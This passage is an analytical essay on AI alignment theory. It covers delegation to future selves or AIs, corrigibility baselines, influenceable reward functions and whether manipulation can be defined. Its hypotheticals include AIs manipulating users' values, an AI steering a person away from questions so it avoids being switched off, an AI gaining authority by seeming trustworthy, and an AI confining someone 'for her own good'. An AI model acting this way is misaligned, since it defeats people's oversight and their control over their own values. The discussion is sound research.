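Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely states, such as a wet day and a dry one. Before a wet day, the agent gives rain a probability of 80%, and before a dry day, it gives dry weather 90%. A bet pays £1 for a correct guess and costs £1 for a wrong one. The person breaks even on average if she guesses for herself, but the agent guesses right every time, so she should let it choose. Total trust is a weaker requirement than reflection here because she needn't adopt the agent's probabilities.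 When she hears that it gives rain 80%, she can be certain of rain, whereas reflection would require her to give it 80% too.

The requirement is much stricter when the agent may want different things from the person. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, including that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that the person can value the agent only if it prefers one act to another whenever she would do so after learning its beliefs and values. An agent whose aims differ even slightly from hers will usually fail, because the difference will matter in at least one possible decision.

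It is far easier to trust the agent with one kind of decision. In another of their examples, a person is 50% sure of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent will be either 60% or 40% confident of rain. She thinks the agent is extremely underconfident, and that rain is certain if the agent is at 60% and impossible if it is at 40%. If the ticket costs 90p and the agent is at 60%, it will refuse a bet that she would accept if she knew its opinion. She should still let it decide, because on her own she would also have refused a 90p ticket. She does better with the agent at prices between 40p and 60p, and no worse at any other price.

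Context also includes what the agent can do, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Alice may come across any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and she can leave a box shut. Bob has the same beliefs and aims, but he may also come across two boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If every available box is equally likely, Alice makes about 0.67 on average and Bob makes 1.9. She should let him act for her even if he charges a fee of 1, although wanting a fee means his aims no longer quite match hers. Reach can also count against an agent. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation among the options that an AI has and people lack.

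Each delegate's main job in the chain is to choose the next one, and that choice determines who makes all the later choices. Trusting someone to choose a successor is therefore much closer to trusting her with everything than to trusting her to buy a ticket. If tomorrow's self values status slightly more than today's person does, and picks successors accordingly, the difference could affect what the final delegate thinks about almost anything.

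A defender could answer that today's person only needs a delegate who will probably do better than the other candidates and better than her own uninformed guess. This standard is more realistic than perfection, and it fits the argument that people already take the same risk in ordinary life. But to apply it properly, she would have to estimate which decisions her delegates will face and how well they would handle them, which the local judgement was supposed to make unnecessary.

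### A friend with good arguments

The proposal would be circular if it treated a delegate as trustworthy whenever nobody had manipulated her, because the chain is meant to help settle what counts as manipulation.

The circularity is only partial, because people can rule out many bad delegates without using the idea of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that someone secretly takes away a chair at 7:05 and leaves an identical one in its place. If asked why the chair looks the same as before, an honest AI can't say that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. In another case, someone has hollowed out Bob's brain and installed a tiny machine that makes him answer "Paris" to a question. It would be plainly false to say that he gave the answer because he learned it at school. In the same way, a person today can find out whether tomorrow's self is an impostor, a prisoner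 or a puppet, and reject it as a delegate, without a theory of legitimate influence.

The hard cases involve ordinary influence. Suppose a woman could have dinner tomorrow with an old friend who thinks she should give away most of her money. She has to choose whether a self who went to the dinner or one who stayed home takes the next step. If she picks the one who went, her chain runs through years of his company, and the final delegate may well say that he helped her see clearly. If she picks the one who stayed home, the final delegate may say that she escaped a domineering man. Each verdict supports the choice that led to it. She wanted to use the chain to find out whether the friend was helping or manipulating her, but she had to take a position on that before the chain could begin.

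His sincerity isn't enough reason to trust him either. A commenter under Byrnes's essay compares a blunt expert determined to correct people's mistakes with an equally determined and well-meaning conspiracy theorist. Being one may feel exactly like being the other. The difference is that one of them is right, but the listener can't use that as a test because she is still trying to find out who is right.

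When Wei Dai raised the problem of the friend, Christiano suggested, among other things, that people could reflect separately until they were wise enough to know whom to trust. He doubted that one mechanism could solve both this problem and ELK, unless somebody solved alignment in a way that made ELK unnecessary.

Separation breaks the circle, because the woman can postpone her decision about the friend. But staying at home also shapes her. If he is right about her money, she will spend those years growing attached to a comfortable life, and may be worse at recognising a good argument when she hears it. Anyone who recommends waiting assumes that solitude is the safer influence, which is also a judgement about legitimate influence.

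The commenter under Byrnes's essay who would combine the values from all of a person's possible paths accepts that this is circular. The person's values determine which futures count, and those futures help determine her values, so the commenter would have the AI look for a combination in which the two are consistent. Some version of this may be unavoidable, since nobody can judge a process of reflection except by the standards she already has. Consistency isn't enough, though, because if Daniel starts out loving paperclips, he will count the futures in which he still loves them, and his future selves will endorse that choice. The method has to start with values that are already reasonably sound, much as Demski's marble has to start inside the bowl.

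The circularity is therefore less damaging for someone like Maya, who begins with sensible views and honest answers to plain questions, than for someone whose starting point is disputed. She can reject the puppets and flatterers first and leave the harder cases to slightly wiser selves, though she can't prove they will be wiser.

### Handing over to an AI

A delegate can be an AI as well as a human, and the commenter who restated the proposal in 2026 thinks this may save it. The commenter guesses that if people only ever deferred to future humans, the results would be garbage once very superintelligent minds were involved. But a person's "future self" can be an aligned AI, and she could hand over to it before AI reached the level at which deferring only to humans stops working.

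The comment doesn't explain how the human chain would fail. It might fail because a sufficiently clever AI could influence people with almost anything it did, which would defeat the averaging. It might also fail because the human delegates could barely understand the futures they had to compare. An AI delegate could understand more, and might be harder to fool.

The plan works only if people have an AI they know to be aligned before the human chain becomes unreliable. But once they have such an AI, they may no longer need the chain, since the plan's purpose was to find a goal that makes a powerful AI safe. If they don't have one in time, adverse selection is a danger again, and an AI that got the job by seeming trustworthy would then choose its own successor.

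A less ambitious reading avoids some of this. Herrmann and colleagues' results show that being aligned enough for one task is a weaker condition than being aligned enough for every task. A person might let an AI check that tomorrow's self has eaten and slept, then let it shorten a list of candidates, and give it more to do if it did these things well. Herrmann and colleagues discuss learning about an agent by trying it repeatedly, and note that this works less well as the stakes rise. People can learn something about the AI from a bad shortlist with little harm, but they can't practise choosing the delegate who decides what happens to everyone.

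Christiano and colleagues neither recommend letting an AI make the decision nor rule it out. They mention that some people might hope to do better that way. Their procedure allows it, since a person can delegate to an AI instead of to her future self, but their priority remains keeping the slower, human path competitive. On their approach, an AI gains authority only if the people in the chain of delegation decide to give it some, and each of them can ask plain questions about it first.

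Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further. The author, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. They could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution didn't. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with decisions that arise during very rapid technological change. Before any general handover, people should look for six things:

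- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motive to scheme
- an ability to do philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to assess
- a willingness to keep revising their values
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period of advising people on the most important ones

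The first condition leaves the main objection to AI delegates standing, since people would still need to know the AI was aligned before they relied on it. The last condition is a sensible precaution, but while a company can be judged on its quarterly results, no similar record would show whether an AI was right about the moral status of an alien form of life.

The third and fourth conditions bring back the problem that the handover was meant to avoid. The AI's values should change, but only for good reasons, so somebody has to distinguish an AI that has learned something about ethics from one that has drifted or been manipulated by another AI. This is the same question as the one about Maya and Ruth, with an AI in place of the teacher. It may be even harder to answer, because people have much less experience of how an AI's mind might go wrong than of how human minds do.

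Bentham's Bulldog and the chain's designers also disagree about who should make the final decision. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people who stayed in control would often reject correct moral conclusions that they found unattractive, and counts this as a reason to take the decision away from them. Under the chain, the same people would be entitled to refuse. If today's person sees that a reflective AI would fill distant galaxies with minds she doesn't care about, and prefers to leave the decision to the person she will be tomorrow, the procedure follows her preference.

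She could be making a terrible mistake. But the argument for overruling her assumes that the AI's conclusion is correct, and she would have to already trust the AI to accept that. An AI with bad reasons for wanting her to hand over to it could make the same argument. The chain at least lets her wait and ask again when she or someone she trusts understands the AI better. Whether she can safely wait depends on how quickly everyone else is handing over to their own AIs.

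## Simpler limits on influence, and the case that no definition will work

Choosing delegates takes a lot of judgement, much of which would be unnecessary if a simple rule could set how far an AI may change people. Researchers have suggested several such rules. None uses future selves as judges, and all would probably have stopped Ruth's AI.

### What the person would have wanted anyway

The no-action baseline is what the person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms used it in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), an attempt at a mathematical measure of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct and control it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes the wider plan of building models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. An AI like this could cheat by staying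 perfectly obedient while changing what those people want. Harms therefore penalizes the AI for any difference between the values it predicts the person will have if it acts and the values it predicts if it does nothing.

Under this rule, nobody has to decide which changes are good. But Harms admits that he can't formally separate counsel from manipulation, so he penalises both. He notes that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

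In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objected that the rule would discourage even plain facts, and Harms answered with the closed shop and the suffering pigs. In these examples, Harms treats the mind as having two parts, a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a part that judges how desirable different outcomes would be. He wants to hold only the judging part to the baseline. He worries that an AI could warp his values with a series of facts, so he doesn't consider a story acceptable just because it is true.

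The rule distinguishes between the two teachers, but it works less well when an AI suggests that a lonely teenager join a choir. If she comes to love music, the rule penalizes the AI for changing her values, no matter how glad she and her parents are.

Other people's influence causes more trouble. If Daniel's AI had done nothing, the paperclip advertisement would have converted him, so in the baseline he loves paperclips. An AI that blocks the advertisement moves him away from the baseline. If the advertisement failed to reach him, the AI would even have a reason to convert him itself.

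Harms accepts this objection and calls his formula inadequate. He would improve it by comparing over a very short time, for example by asking what Daniel would value if the AI froze for the next minute. A minute of inaction would hardly change him, so the AI could build him a shelter from advertisers if he asked for one. But a year has about 525,600 minutes, so a rule that allows any shift too small to matter in one minute could allow a very large shift over a year. Ruth's AI worked slowly, so it could pass such a rule. Forbidding even the smallest shifts would leave the AI able to say almost nothing.

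Another suggestion put to Harms is that each instruction should permit a limited amount of influence. Someone who says "teach me about philosophy" expects to change her mind about something. The AI would consider the many ways to teach her and choose a typical one, neither unusually persuasive nor so careful that she learns nothing. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI might use the permitted influence badly. For example, a propagandist could offer the AI money or computers to push her towards his views, and the AI could do so without exceeding the limit.

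"Doing nothing" is also unclear for an AI that someone already relies on. If Maya has consulted her AI every day for five years, the baseline could be Maya after it goes silent this morning, or Maya as she would be if she had never had one. These two versions of Maya may want quite different things.

### An AI with no stake in the conclusion

Ruth's AI had a stake in her decision. A different rule would allow an AI to inform people, even if the information changes them greatly, as long as the AI doesn't choose its words to produce a particular change. Byrnes thinks this rule has considerable merit and fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well.

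Byrnes still rejects it, because he thinks the most important job for a very capable AI is to work out true and surprising things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He wants something like an argumentative friend who notices where people are confused and keeps trying better explanations. An AI like this is clearly trying to affect what people believe, and their beliefs affect what they want. He doubts that an AI could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood it.

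A commenter replied that the AI could aim for understanding without aiming for agreement. Suppose it finds strong evidence that a company's new model is dangerous. It would make sure the engineers could follow the evidence and the argument. If they understood both but still dismissed the conclusion because of a bias, the AI would not look for a way around the bias.

A good history teacher can already mark an essay on the causes of a war without caring which side the pupil blames. An AI's explanations could be tested in a similar way. Listeners would restate the argument and the best objection to it, and an examiner would grade their answers without knowing whether they agreed with the argument.

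This seems a good answer to Byrnes's objection as he states it, but the rule would also have to cover the choice of what to explain, since Ruth understood every account her AI chose to show her. An AI could also decide that a person who still disagrees hasn't understood, and keep explaining until she gives in. That would be reasonable for a proof in arithmetic, where understanding every step leaves little room for doubt, but not for an argument that she should give away most of her money. And if the new model is dangerous, an AI that stops once the engineers understand might stop too soon.

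Another commenter under Byrnes's essay would forbid AIs to optimise for people's beliefs except in certain permitted ways, often considering only the short term. Early on, an AI could help AI companies understand risks. It could also help write a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. It would answer the drafters' questions clearly but wouldn't consider how their new beliefs might later affect the document or their actions. If it thought the usual reading of some rule would turn out badly, it could leave a note explaining why, but it couldn't quietly frame the discussion to get a different rule. Later, when people are reflecting on their values, AIs might offer guidance only on some questions of fact.

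The commenter accepts that this would make the AI's help worse in some cases. A short-term view also protects people less than it might seem to. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single short conversation changed many people's opinions. An AI that considers only the current conversation may still try to persuade the person it is talking to.

### Standards the person holds today

People could also tell the AI what they object to. A user might instruct it not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to ask her about borderline cases. She wouldn't need a theory of manipulation, because she could decide each case as it came up and correct the AI when it misunderstood. This approach requires an AI whose main aim is to follow instructions.

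Two commenters under Byrnes's essay disagreed about how well this would work. One favoured it and imagined an AI that partly wants to avoid manipulation and partly wants a future full of pretty pink ponies. He thought the result might be a little manipulation and a lot of ponies, which would be acceptable. The other didn't want an AI that promotes ponies by any means he wouldn't call manipulation at the time. From outside the situation, he expected severe manipulation, even though the version of him inside it would disagree.

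The first commenter thought it contradictory to suppose that an AI could lead him to something he now finds repugnant without manipulating him by his own standards. An honest AI would tell him that it likes ponies and plans to keep emphasising how wonderful they are. He could allow this or tell it to stop, and he could still object later. If an honest, obedient AI persuaded him to want a particular future, he probably liked that sort of future all along.

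The other said he would switch such an AI off. But the AI would have a reason to prevent that, perhaps by steering him away from the question that would reveal its plans or by arranging for somebody else to ask it. It could also commit itself to a milder plan before he asked, so that the honest answer sounded less alarming. The AI could do all this without openly breaking his standards, since it would be looking for whatever produces the most ponies without making him object.

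Suppose there are a million ways to make someone want ponies, and he would recognise all but 1,000 of them as manipulation. An AI that searches for the most effective approach he would allow will choose one of those 1,000, while an AI that doesn't care about ponies has no reason to search. The first commenter had in mind an AI closer to the second, which wants above all to follow his instructions and uses all its intelligence to avoid manipulating him. So the disagreement is mostly about whether developers could build an AI with no strong competing goal. The sceptic doubts it, and points out that current training could easily give an AI such a goal, like a desire for positive feedback.

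Even a perfectly obedient AI would need to know which standards to use when a person's standards change over time. On the first evening, Ruth would have objected if her AI had told her that her attachment to her pupils was guilt. By the third year, she might have found the remark helpful. If the AI keeps using her original standards, she can never improve them, but if it updates them as she changes, its own influence can loosen them.

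### Whose preferences count, and when

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this choice formally. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each move. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ. A person's cognitive state includes anything about her that affects how she judges the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the situation.

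Someone then has to decide which cognitive state scores each action. Let r(θ, *t*) be the score that state θ gives to what the AI does at step *t*. The AI chooses its actions to get the highest expected total over all the steps, and four of the possible totals are:

- **Initial preferences:** the sum of r(θ₀, *t*), where θ₀ is the person's state at the start.
- **Current preferences:** the sum of r(θₜ, *t*), where θₜ is her state at that step.
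- **Final preferences:** the sum of r(θ_H, *t*), where θ_H is her state at the end.
- **Naturally drifting preferences:** the sum of r(θ*ₜ, *t*), where θ*ₜ is the state she would have been in at that step if the AI had done nothing.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he will be a believer at the next step, and if it leaves him alone, he will be his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Bob the believer gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown them. If each step is a day and the process lasts ten days, the AI does best as follows:

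| Preferences that count | If Bob starts as his ordinary self | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Shows him conspiracy theories every day |
| Current | Shows them every day | Shows them every day |
| Final | Shows them every day | Shows them every day |
| Naturally drifting | Leaves him alone | Shows them on the first day, then stops |

If the AI uses current preferences, it accepts a loss of 100 on the first day in return for nine days at 100 each. The total is 800, compared with 100 for leaving Bob alone. If it uses final preferences, there is no loss on the first day, because the believer it creates also approves of that day. Judging by final preferences is the test of later approval from the start of the report, and it would favour converting Bob even if the process lasted only one day. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training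 chatbots on human ratings resembles this test, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences protects ordinary Bob, but it also keeps the believer as he is. If he recovered by chance, the AI would convert him again, because his preferences on the first day still determine the score. Serving initial preferences can also push someone away from what he wanted at first. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

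Judging the AI by naturally drifting preferences gives the most sensible results for Bob, since the AI lets the believer recover. This approach uses the same baseline as Harms, but to judge the AI's actions rather than to limit how far the person may change. The AI therefore can't help someone develop better preferences than she would have reached without it. It might still push Derek into poetry if he would otherwise have kept longing for it.

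Carroll and colleagues also tried a rule closer to Harms's, which allows only plans that let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only plan that qualified was to do nothing. Shortening the AI's planning horizon didn't reliably help either. An AI that plans only one step ahead won't accept a lower score now to convert Bob, but it will show people clickbait that they enjoy now and resent later.

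Their own suggestion is more permissive. An AI may influence someone if every self she could become would rate its plan at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Maya's AI might pass this test if a Maya who stayed in teaching would also be glad to have learned about commission. But Bob's two selves disagree so strongly that the AI is never allowed to show him a conspiracy theory, even if he starts as a believer and asks for one.

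The most important result comes from a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has some energy she is glad of them and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her. Yet Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. An AI following a rule based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will either not nudge Diana or lead Bob to believe the conspiracy theories.

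This applies to cross-world evaluation too, if the AI considers only these two actions. The average score is 0 for nudging Diana and −45 for leaving her alone, so the AI nudges her. The same calculation leads it to convert Bob. In a realistic case it would consider many more actions, and few of them would make Bob a believer. The delegates in the chain can also consider more than the scores. Tired Diana can watch predicted footage of herself after a run and decide that she trusts that woman's judgement, while Bob can watch the believer and decide that he doesn't trust his. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant.

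They conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what an AI should optimise when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

### Whether manipulation can be defined at all

Byrnes is less hopeful. He suspects that manipulation has no "true name", meaning a definition precise enough to still work even if an AI looks for loopholes or comes to understand the world in very different terms from ours.

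His argument starts with how people think about choice. Suppose Bob lies to a colleague about what a button does, and she presses it. Most people would say Bob caused the button press and his colleague was only his instrument. Byrnes thinks they are tracing events back to an act of free will, which they imagine has no cause. On this view, a person is manipulated when their action traces back to someone else's will.

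But Bob's wishes also have causes, including his biology, his upbringing and whatever happened to him that morning. The better anyone can predict a person from such causes, the harder it is to see the person's will as the original cause of what they do. A very capable AI could predict people extremely well. Byrnes compares it to a programmer writing code or someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no use for the idea of letting the rocks decide for themselves.

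Byrnes is only partly reassured that people have the same mistaken picture and still manage to help each other. The moon seems to follow him when he goes out at night, but he could still work at NASA, because he would plan a lunar mission with equations, not that impression. An AI might similarly plan with its detailed model of people, which doesn't use the concept of manipulation. He adds that humans who learn to influence others mostly take full advantage of it, and call it inspiration or leadership.

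He also considers having the AI avoid large effects of any kind, but good advice can change a life as much as manipulation can.

Several commenters thought that Byrnes had given up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will, as a case where two agents have preferences and one tells the other falsehoods or partial truths. The second agent then forms mistaken beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the first. Another commenter borrowed the idea of wanting from control theory, where a system controls for something if it keeps pushing an error towards zero. A thermostat controls for 20 degrees even if we know exactly who set it and how it works.

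Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday concept can overlap with a precise one, and that it is pointless to argue over whether they are really the same. He had wanted readers to take seriously that the word may not refer to anything precise. The definition of deception illustrates both points. It is clear and useful, and it may cover the accounts Ruth's AI left out. But it doesn't cover the stories about pigs, which can change a listener's values without giving him any false beliefs.

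Other commenters offered complete definitions. One appealed to evolution and defined counsel as persuading someone for her own good, and manipulation as persuading her to do something that is bad for her and good for you. "Good" here means good for her evolutionary fitness, which few people care about when they choose a career. Under this definition, showing a smoker a faked scan of his lungs would also be counsel if it got him to quit. Another commenter described the will as a desire for whatever a person judges by reason to be good, so that counsel helps someone reason more clearly and manipulation leads her away from the truth or bypasses her reason. This is closer to what most people mean by the two words. But someone still has to say what clear reasoning about basic values would look like, and a friend who wants a woman to give away her money will say he is helping her reason clearly.

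In the most ambitious reply, a commenter argued that a precise concept must exist even if nobody has found it. Intelligent minds solve large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part of a mind working on one small problem could take over the other parts, the mind would never finish anything complicated. So any very capable mind must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other, and people might be able to learn from it. The commenter admitted that this argument doesn't identify the concept.

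Byrnes pictured someone who has to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes to look nice that evening. She doesn't put it in a very hot dryer, because the larger aim of looking nice stays at the back of her mind. He thought the example taught only the familiar lesson that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind. The commenter answered that people often lose sight of the larger aim. Even if the argument is right, a rule that stops parts of one mind from interfering with each other may not show how an AI should treat a separate person who is still working out what she wants.

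The part of Byrnes's case that rests on free will seems weaker than the rest. A concept can stay useful after we find a more detailed explanation of what it describes, as temperature did after physicists explained it by the motion of molecules. His better argument doesn't depend on free will. Suppose developers give up on a definition and train an AI to share people's sense of which influences are good. If the AI also has some other strong goal, it could gradually shift people's sense over many years without doing anything that people at the time would condemn. One commenter thought the AI's concern for people's judgement would lead it to recognise this as a trick and object. Byrnes agrees that it might, but isn't sure this concern would outweigh its other goal.

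### Locking someone up for her own good

In another discussion, Byrnes gave an example of how much the timing of a goal matters. If an AI's goal is for him to end up with power, its best plan might be to imprison him somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible for itself, and hand it over to him years later. If the goal is for him to keep power continuously, that plan fails as soon as the AI imprisons him. Byrnes doesn't recommend either goal as a way to make AI safe.

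The simplest version of the chain of delegates could allow the same plan. Only the final delegate scores the AI's actions, and in 2080 she may be pleased with what the AI achieved while it kept somebody locked up in 2026. Choosing the most trustworthy self each day wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a woman who spends tomorrow in a quiet locked room, with good food, a library and no advertisements, might be a better judge by the evening than one who spends it stuck in traffic.

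Local judgement does better, because she also judges whether she likes what would happen to her over the next 24 hours. She doesn't need to know anything about 2080 to say that she doesn't want to be locked up. But her answer has to count as a verdict on what the AI does to her, not just as information about whom she trusts. Christiano and colleagues allow for this in the version where every delegate also has a say about her own surroundings.

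This probably rules out sudden imprisonment, but gradual imprisonment is harder to exclude. The AI might lock the door at night after a burglary nearby, then suggest that she work from home, and then offer to do the shopping. Each day would be almost the same as the day before, and she might like all of them. If she asked when she had last left the house, an honest AI would tell her it was four months ago, but by then she might not mind.

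A real danger outside, such as an epidemic, might also lead her to prefer the locked room, and she would be right to. An AI trying to confine her could then let the epidemic happen. The chain partly protects against this because she compares all the worlds the AI could bring about, including those in which it stopped the disease and she could go out.

It is harder to decide how much she may consider beyond the 24 hours. Patients agree to a miserable week in hospital because of what they expect afterwards. If a local judgement had to ignore later benefits, the AI could never arrange an operation for anyone. But if she may consider them, the AI can also offer her more power than she has ever had as a reason to spend a year indoors first. She might accept, but unlike the prisoner in Byrnes's example, she could refuse.

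## Whether the chain and the averaging give a definite answer

Even if every delegate judges sensibly and can refuse what she dislikes, the AI still needs a single verdict to act on. It is supposed to get one by following the delegates' choices for a long time and combining the opinions of many possible selves. Either step might fail to produce a single verdict, and even a definite verdict may have little to do with good judgement.

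### Loops, dead ends and small differences

Suppose Clara's AI considers two versions of her next year, one in the city and one in a village. City Clara is busy and thinks Village Clara, who has time to read, would decide better. Village Clara feels out of touch and would rather leave the decision to City Clara. The procedure allows them to choose each other, because delegates can choose from all the worlds the AI is considering. If City Clara is the first delegate, she is also the third and the 9,999th, while Village Clara is the 10,000th. If they disagree about what the AI should do today, the verdict depends on whether the designers chose an odd or an even number of steps.

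Adding candidates doesn't solve this. If there are *N* candidates and each has a fixed choice of successor, the chain must return to someone it has already reached within *N* steps, and then repeat. It settles on one person only if it reaches someone who would pick herself. The designers could rule out exact repetition by requiring each delegate to live later than the one before, but opinions could still cycle, as when people become strict, tire of it, relax, regret that and become strict again.

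One remedy is to average over the loop, giving each Clara equal weight. Chance can have a similar effect. If City Clara has a 10% chance of keeping the decision each time she has it, and Village Clara always hands it over, the probabilities settle at about 53% for City Clara and 47% for Village Clara, whoever starts. But the two still disagree, so the AI has to combine their opinions somehow.

A chain can also settle too soon. Suppose one delegate becomes so afraid of changing that she trusts only a successor who agrees with her about everything. Her successor feels the same way, and the verdict never changes again. The man who avoids arguments against his religion starts out like this, but anyone's chain could reach such a self by accident. If the chance is 0.01% a day and nobody ever recovers, about 84% of chains will have frozen after 50 years, and nearly all will freeze eventually. A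 very long chain therefore tends to end with whichever outlook most reliably leads people to choose successors who share it, and it may do so only by making them stubborn.

Small differences at the start cause another problem. A forum post, *How path dependent are human values*, describes two ways values might depend on circumstances. Let *x*ₖ be the state of the world at step *k* and *h*ₖ the hidden state that determines what a person values. If *h*ₖ depends on both *x*ₖ and *h*ₖ₋₁, we need to know the whole history of the world since the start to work out the person's values. If it depends only on *x*ₖ, their present situation is enough. The post treats the extent to which human values depend on history as an empirical question. The chain builds in some dependence on history, because each self chooses the next.

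How much this matters depends on whether differences grow or shrink. If two nearly identical Claras become 1% more different every month, the gap between them will be about 390 times as large after 50 years, so the final delegate's opinion could depend on what Clara heard on the radio this morning. If they become 1% less different every month, the gap will shrink to about a four-hundredth of its original size.

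"Run it for a long time" would therefore be well defined only if, after some point, the delegates all agreed on which of today's actions they like best. They could all want the AI to lock the door tonight, for example, and still disagree about everything else. The answer should also stay the same if the AI starts the chain a minute later or uses weekly steps instead of daily ones. A frozen chain could pass both tests, so the designers would need a separate safeguard against freezing.

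These conditions probably hold for many decisions, since hardly any delegate would want the AI to let Clara starve. They are most doubtful for decisions that depend on contested values, where the chain is most needed. An AI could follow many chains from slightly different starting points and average their endpoints, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Moral weight for cats and dogs

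The commenter who restated the proposal under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* gives the example of an AI that can show someone many experiences that would change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. Earlier experiences affect her more than later ones, so even if the AI showed her all of them, her final view would depend on the order.

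Suppose her present view is 0 and positive numbers mean caring more about cats. The first experience moves her by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and experience number *t* by 1/2ᵗ, each towards either cats or dogs. After three experiences there are eight possible selves, at −7/8, −5/8, −3/8, −1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. With more experiences, the selves spread evenly over the range from −1 to 1.

An AI that chose the sequence could put her almost anywhere in that range. But if every sequence counts equally, the selves who moved towards cats balance those who moved towards dogs. The mean and median of their views both stay at 0, so the AI can't justify pushing her either way, even though half of her possible selves end up more than 1/2 away from where she started.

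This result depends on the symmetry. Suppose the experiences are films, and the AI picks each one at random from a library with six films that favour cats for every four that favour dogs. The mean then moves to 0.2 because the library has more films that favour cats, even though she has no better reason than before to care about cats.

The commenter's other case is asymmetric. One powerful experience would move her by 1 towards cats, and nothing would move her towards dogs. If the futures in which she has the experience get a total weight of *p*, the mean moves by *p*. The commenter suggests that it would be natural to give equal weight to having the experience and never having it, which would move the mean by 0.5. The median stays at 0 while *p* is below 1/2 and jumps to 1 when *p* goes above it, so rare influences don't affect it, but a small change in *p* near 1/2 can move it all the way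 from 0 to 1.

It isn't obvious where the weights should come from. If every action counts equally, the result depends on how the actions are listed. The paperclip advertisement was one of four that Daniel might see. If the marketer makes ten versions of it with different music, ten of the 13 possible Daniels love paperclips, and the paperclip outcome wins. The AI could count all ten as one advertisement because they have the same effect, but it would need a rule for when two effects are similar enough.

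Another option is to give complicated actions less weight. The commenter suggests that creating the experience might be "very complex and weird", which would reduce *p*, or that shielding her from it might be, which would raise *p*. A standard method halves an action's weight for every extra bit (binary digit) in its description, so an action that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. But the length of a description depends on the language and on the situation. Not showing the film is the simplest action in a quiet house, but if every screen in town is already playing it, keeping her away from it takes an elaborate plan. Weighting by simplicity would therefore often favour whatever was going to happen anyway.

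She could also set the weights herself, perhaps using the probability that she will have the experience. If she expected to learn from it, the average would then be the opinion she should hold today under van Fraassen's reflection principle. But this only works if the probability doesn't depend on the average, and here the AI uses the average to decide whether she has the experience.

### When most conditions are bad ones

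Averaging has a different weakness if most possible conditions damage people's reasoning, as in the earlier example of the atmosphere. Suppose the AI considers 20 mixtures of air and people reason well in only two of them. The verdicts from those two get a tenth of the weight in the mean and none in the median. Giving everyone longer to think makes this worse, because the people in the other 18 keep deteriorating.

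With Christiano and colleagues' presumption in favor of familiar conditions, the sane verdict would win a vote only if each familiar air mixture counted more than nine times as much as each unfamiliar one. The AI wouldn't need to understand why unfamiliar air is harmful. If no familiar mixture were available, it would choose the closest match as the safest.

This requires a way to measure closeness. The crews of Skylab, an American space station of the 1970s, breathed air that was about 70% oxygen at a third of sea-level pressure. People in La Paz, high in the Andes, breathe the usual mixture at about two-thirds of sea-level pressure. La Paz's air is closer to sea-level air in its mixture, but Skylab's was closer in how much oxygen each breath contained. Physiologists know a good deal about which of these matters, but nobody knows as much about which features of a conversation, a school or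 a society people need to reason well.

Christiano and colleagues rightly refuse to favour the default world, though doing so would be simpler. The default in most places includes ordinary air, but it also includes whatever the most successful advertisers have arranged.

Manipulators might shape most of the other futures too. Suppose that in 18 of Clara's 20 futures she talks every day to an AI companion that an advertiser controls, and in the other two she has no such companion. The damaged verdict wins 18 to two, as it did with the air. The presumption for familiar conditions helps here, since people have lived without AI companions for nearly all of history. It helps less against a charismatic preacher or a rumour passed on by friends, because people have always lived with both. Unlike the air, a manipulator who knew about the presumption could also make something new look familiar.

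The AI would see the same 18-to-two split if 18 Claras had heard a good argument and two hadn't. To tell these cases apart, it has to know how the 18 came to agree.

### Means, medians and votes

Even with agreed weights, there are many ways to combine the opinions. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew studies how a person should decide when her values may change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he says he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued.

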